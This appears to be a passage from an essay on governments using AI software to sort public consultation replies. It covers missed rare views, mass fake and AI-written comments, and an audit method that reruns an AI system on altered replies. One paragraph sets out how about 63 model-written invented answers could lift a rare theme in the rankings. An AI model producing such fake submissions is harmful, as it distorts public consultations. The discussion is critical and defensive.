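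Human analysts also miss rare views. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from a sample of 100 to 200 replies. If one respondent in 1,000 holds a view, a sample of 200 replies has an 82 per cent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of missing it. Software can draw up the list from every reply, and the department's tool searches specifically for rare themes. But in the blind test it found only about 75 per cent of the themes that people had found.

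Under the old method, officials read every reply and could notice something not on the list. That safeguard is disappearing. In the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, ministers said that major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reviewing each response. The Department for Transport suggests making formal checks of the labelling optional, and it had rolled out its tool by April 2026, according to Horton's *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026). Officials could use some of the time saved to look for unusual replies, such as those that share the fewest themes with others.

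The department reports that its 2023 research found that the public was receptive to AI analysis of consultations. It also cites a national survey in which only 30 per cent of people said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. People may accept software that sorts their replies but still distrust what the government does with the results.

### Replies written by AI

Counting themes lets anyone who can produce a lot of replies influence the result. This problem is older than language models. When the American communications regulator consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a college student had submitted under invented names.

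Those comments were often easy to spot because they repeated the same phrases, but language models can word each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change health coverage for poor people in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people he tested did no better than chance at telling which comments a machine had written. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments.

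Rankings are easy to manipulate when they are based on few answers. On the Scottish question about cosmetic procedures, Consult found the rarest theme in six answers and the fourth most common in 68. Adding 63 invented answers that mentioned the rarest theme would have moved it from tenth place to fourth. Writing them with a language model would take perhaps an hour.

A government could make people prove their identity before replying, but this would deter some of them, especially those who fear the authority they are writing to. Banning AI-written text would be worse, because the problem is invented people, and a disabled claimant who dictates her experience to a chatbot has as much right to be heard as someone who writes well. Officials can reduce the damage by looking for facts and arguments they had not considered, because a thousand copies of a weak argument add nothing to it. This would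 also protect the ten people who know about the blood disorder.

### Two towns with the same consultation

Sorting people's responses accurately does not give them influence. The water review asked people to choose their first priority for the future of the water system, and 361 explained an answer that was not on the list. Nationalisation was the most common theme, appearing in 19 per cent of those explanations. The government had ruled it out when it set up the review, so even perfect sorting could not have helped the people who wanted it.

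Suppose two towns, Northville and Southville, consult residents about closing a swimming pool. They ask the same questions, get the same 2,000 replies and use the same software, which correctly reports that 70 per cent want to keep the pool. Both councils thank the residents and close the pool. Northville's councillors had been undecided and chose closure because of the cost of repairs. Southville's had agreed to close the pool three months before the consultation opened.

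Residents could look for signs that Southville had already decided, such as a signed demolition contract, a budget that already counts the savings, or a questionnaire that leaves out the option of repairing the pool. None of these signs is conclusive, since a careful council also budgets for decisions it might make. English courts can quash a decision if a public body consulted after it had made up its mind, or did not conscientiously consider the replies. DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about whether software can meet the requirement to read and consider every response. A court case can also bring internal emails to light, but few residents will sue over a swimming pool.

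An auditor can use a better method if software does more than count replies. Suppose both towns also use an AI system to read the replies and recommend a decision. The auditor can alter the real replies to make a second set in which 70 per cent of people want to close the pool, keeping the length and style the same. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so she runs the system 100 times on each set. In Northville, it recommends closing the pool in 40 runs with the real replies and 85 with the altered ones, so the replies have a substantial influence. In Southville, it recommends closure in 89 runs with the real replies and 91 with the altered ones. The difference of 2 points has a margin of error of about 8, so she can rule out a large influence but not a small one.

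She could then add 20 replies that make a new argument, such as that the pool is the only one nearby with a hoist for disabled swimmers, and see whether that argument ever appears in the recommendation. This would reveal a system that responds to majorities but misses rare information. She should also check whether adding 1,000 near-identical replies changes the recommendation, which would show that the system is responding to volume.

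Nobody can rerun a group of councillors like this, so delegating advice to software could make citizens' influence easier to measure than it was when people did the work. Kulveit and colleagues call for measures of whether democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and rerunning the model would be one. The auditor would need the replies, the exact version of the model and the council's instructions to it. The instructions matter because telling the model to assume that the pool must close could explain Southville's result.

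The Incubator for AI has published Consult's code, so outsiders could repeat the sorting if they had the replies. But the replies may not be published. When asked in parliament about the water review's submissions, a minister answered that the Commission, not the government, would decide whether to publish them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. Publishing personal replies raises privacy problems, which an auditor bound by confidentiality could avoid.

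The test covers only the software, so Southville's system could pass every test even if the councillors ignored its recommendation, leaving residents with no influence. To check the councillors, the auditor could ask them to file a statement before the consultation begins, saying which options are open and what evidence would change their minds. They could write something vague or untrue, but they would at least have to explain a later decision that contradicted it.

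### Which earlier findings apply

Research on consultation suggests that people could remain fairly content with participation that changes nothing, since students thought a procedure fairer when they could speak, even if they spoke too late to affect the decision. But a human experimenter had listened to those students, and people may value a hearing less if they learn that only software read their reply. Rising trust would be poor evidence that citizens still had influence, because Wuttke and colleagues found that descriptions of helpful AI raised both trust and the sense of losing control.

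The research on turnout applies less well to government by AI. Voters in the bailout countries could read the lenders' terms in the newspapers, but ministers who gradually came to rely on AI advice would have no reason to announce that elections mattered less. Voters might not notice that they had less choice, so steady turnout would not show that their votes still had the same effect.

Findings about central banks apply mainly where an AI system has one clear task, because AI advice spread across many departments has no published target and no governor to answer for it. Findings about partisan motives may apply more widely. Americans were more willing to let AI replace a central banker if the other party's president had appointed that banker, and this may also be true in other areas, at least while the other party is in power.

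The welfare and grading scandals offer the least reassurance, because they depended on victims who could show that a result was wrong. If a system applied the benefit rules correctly in every case, but the advice shaping those rules took less and less account of what voters want, no claimant would have a mistaken decision to show a reporter.
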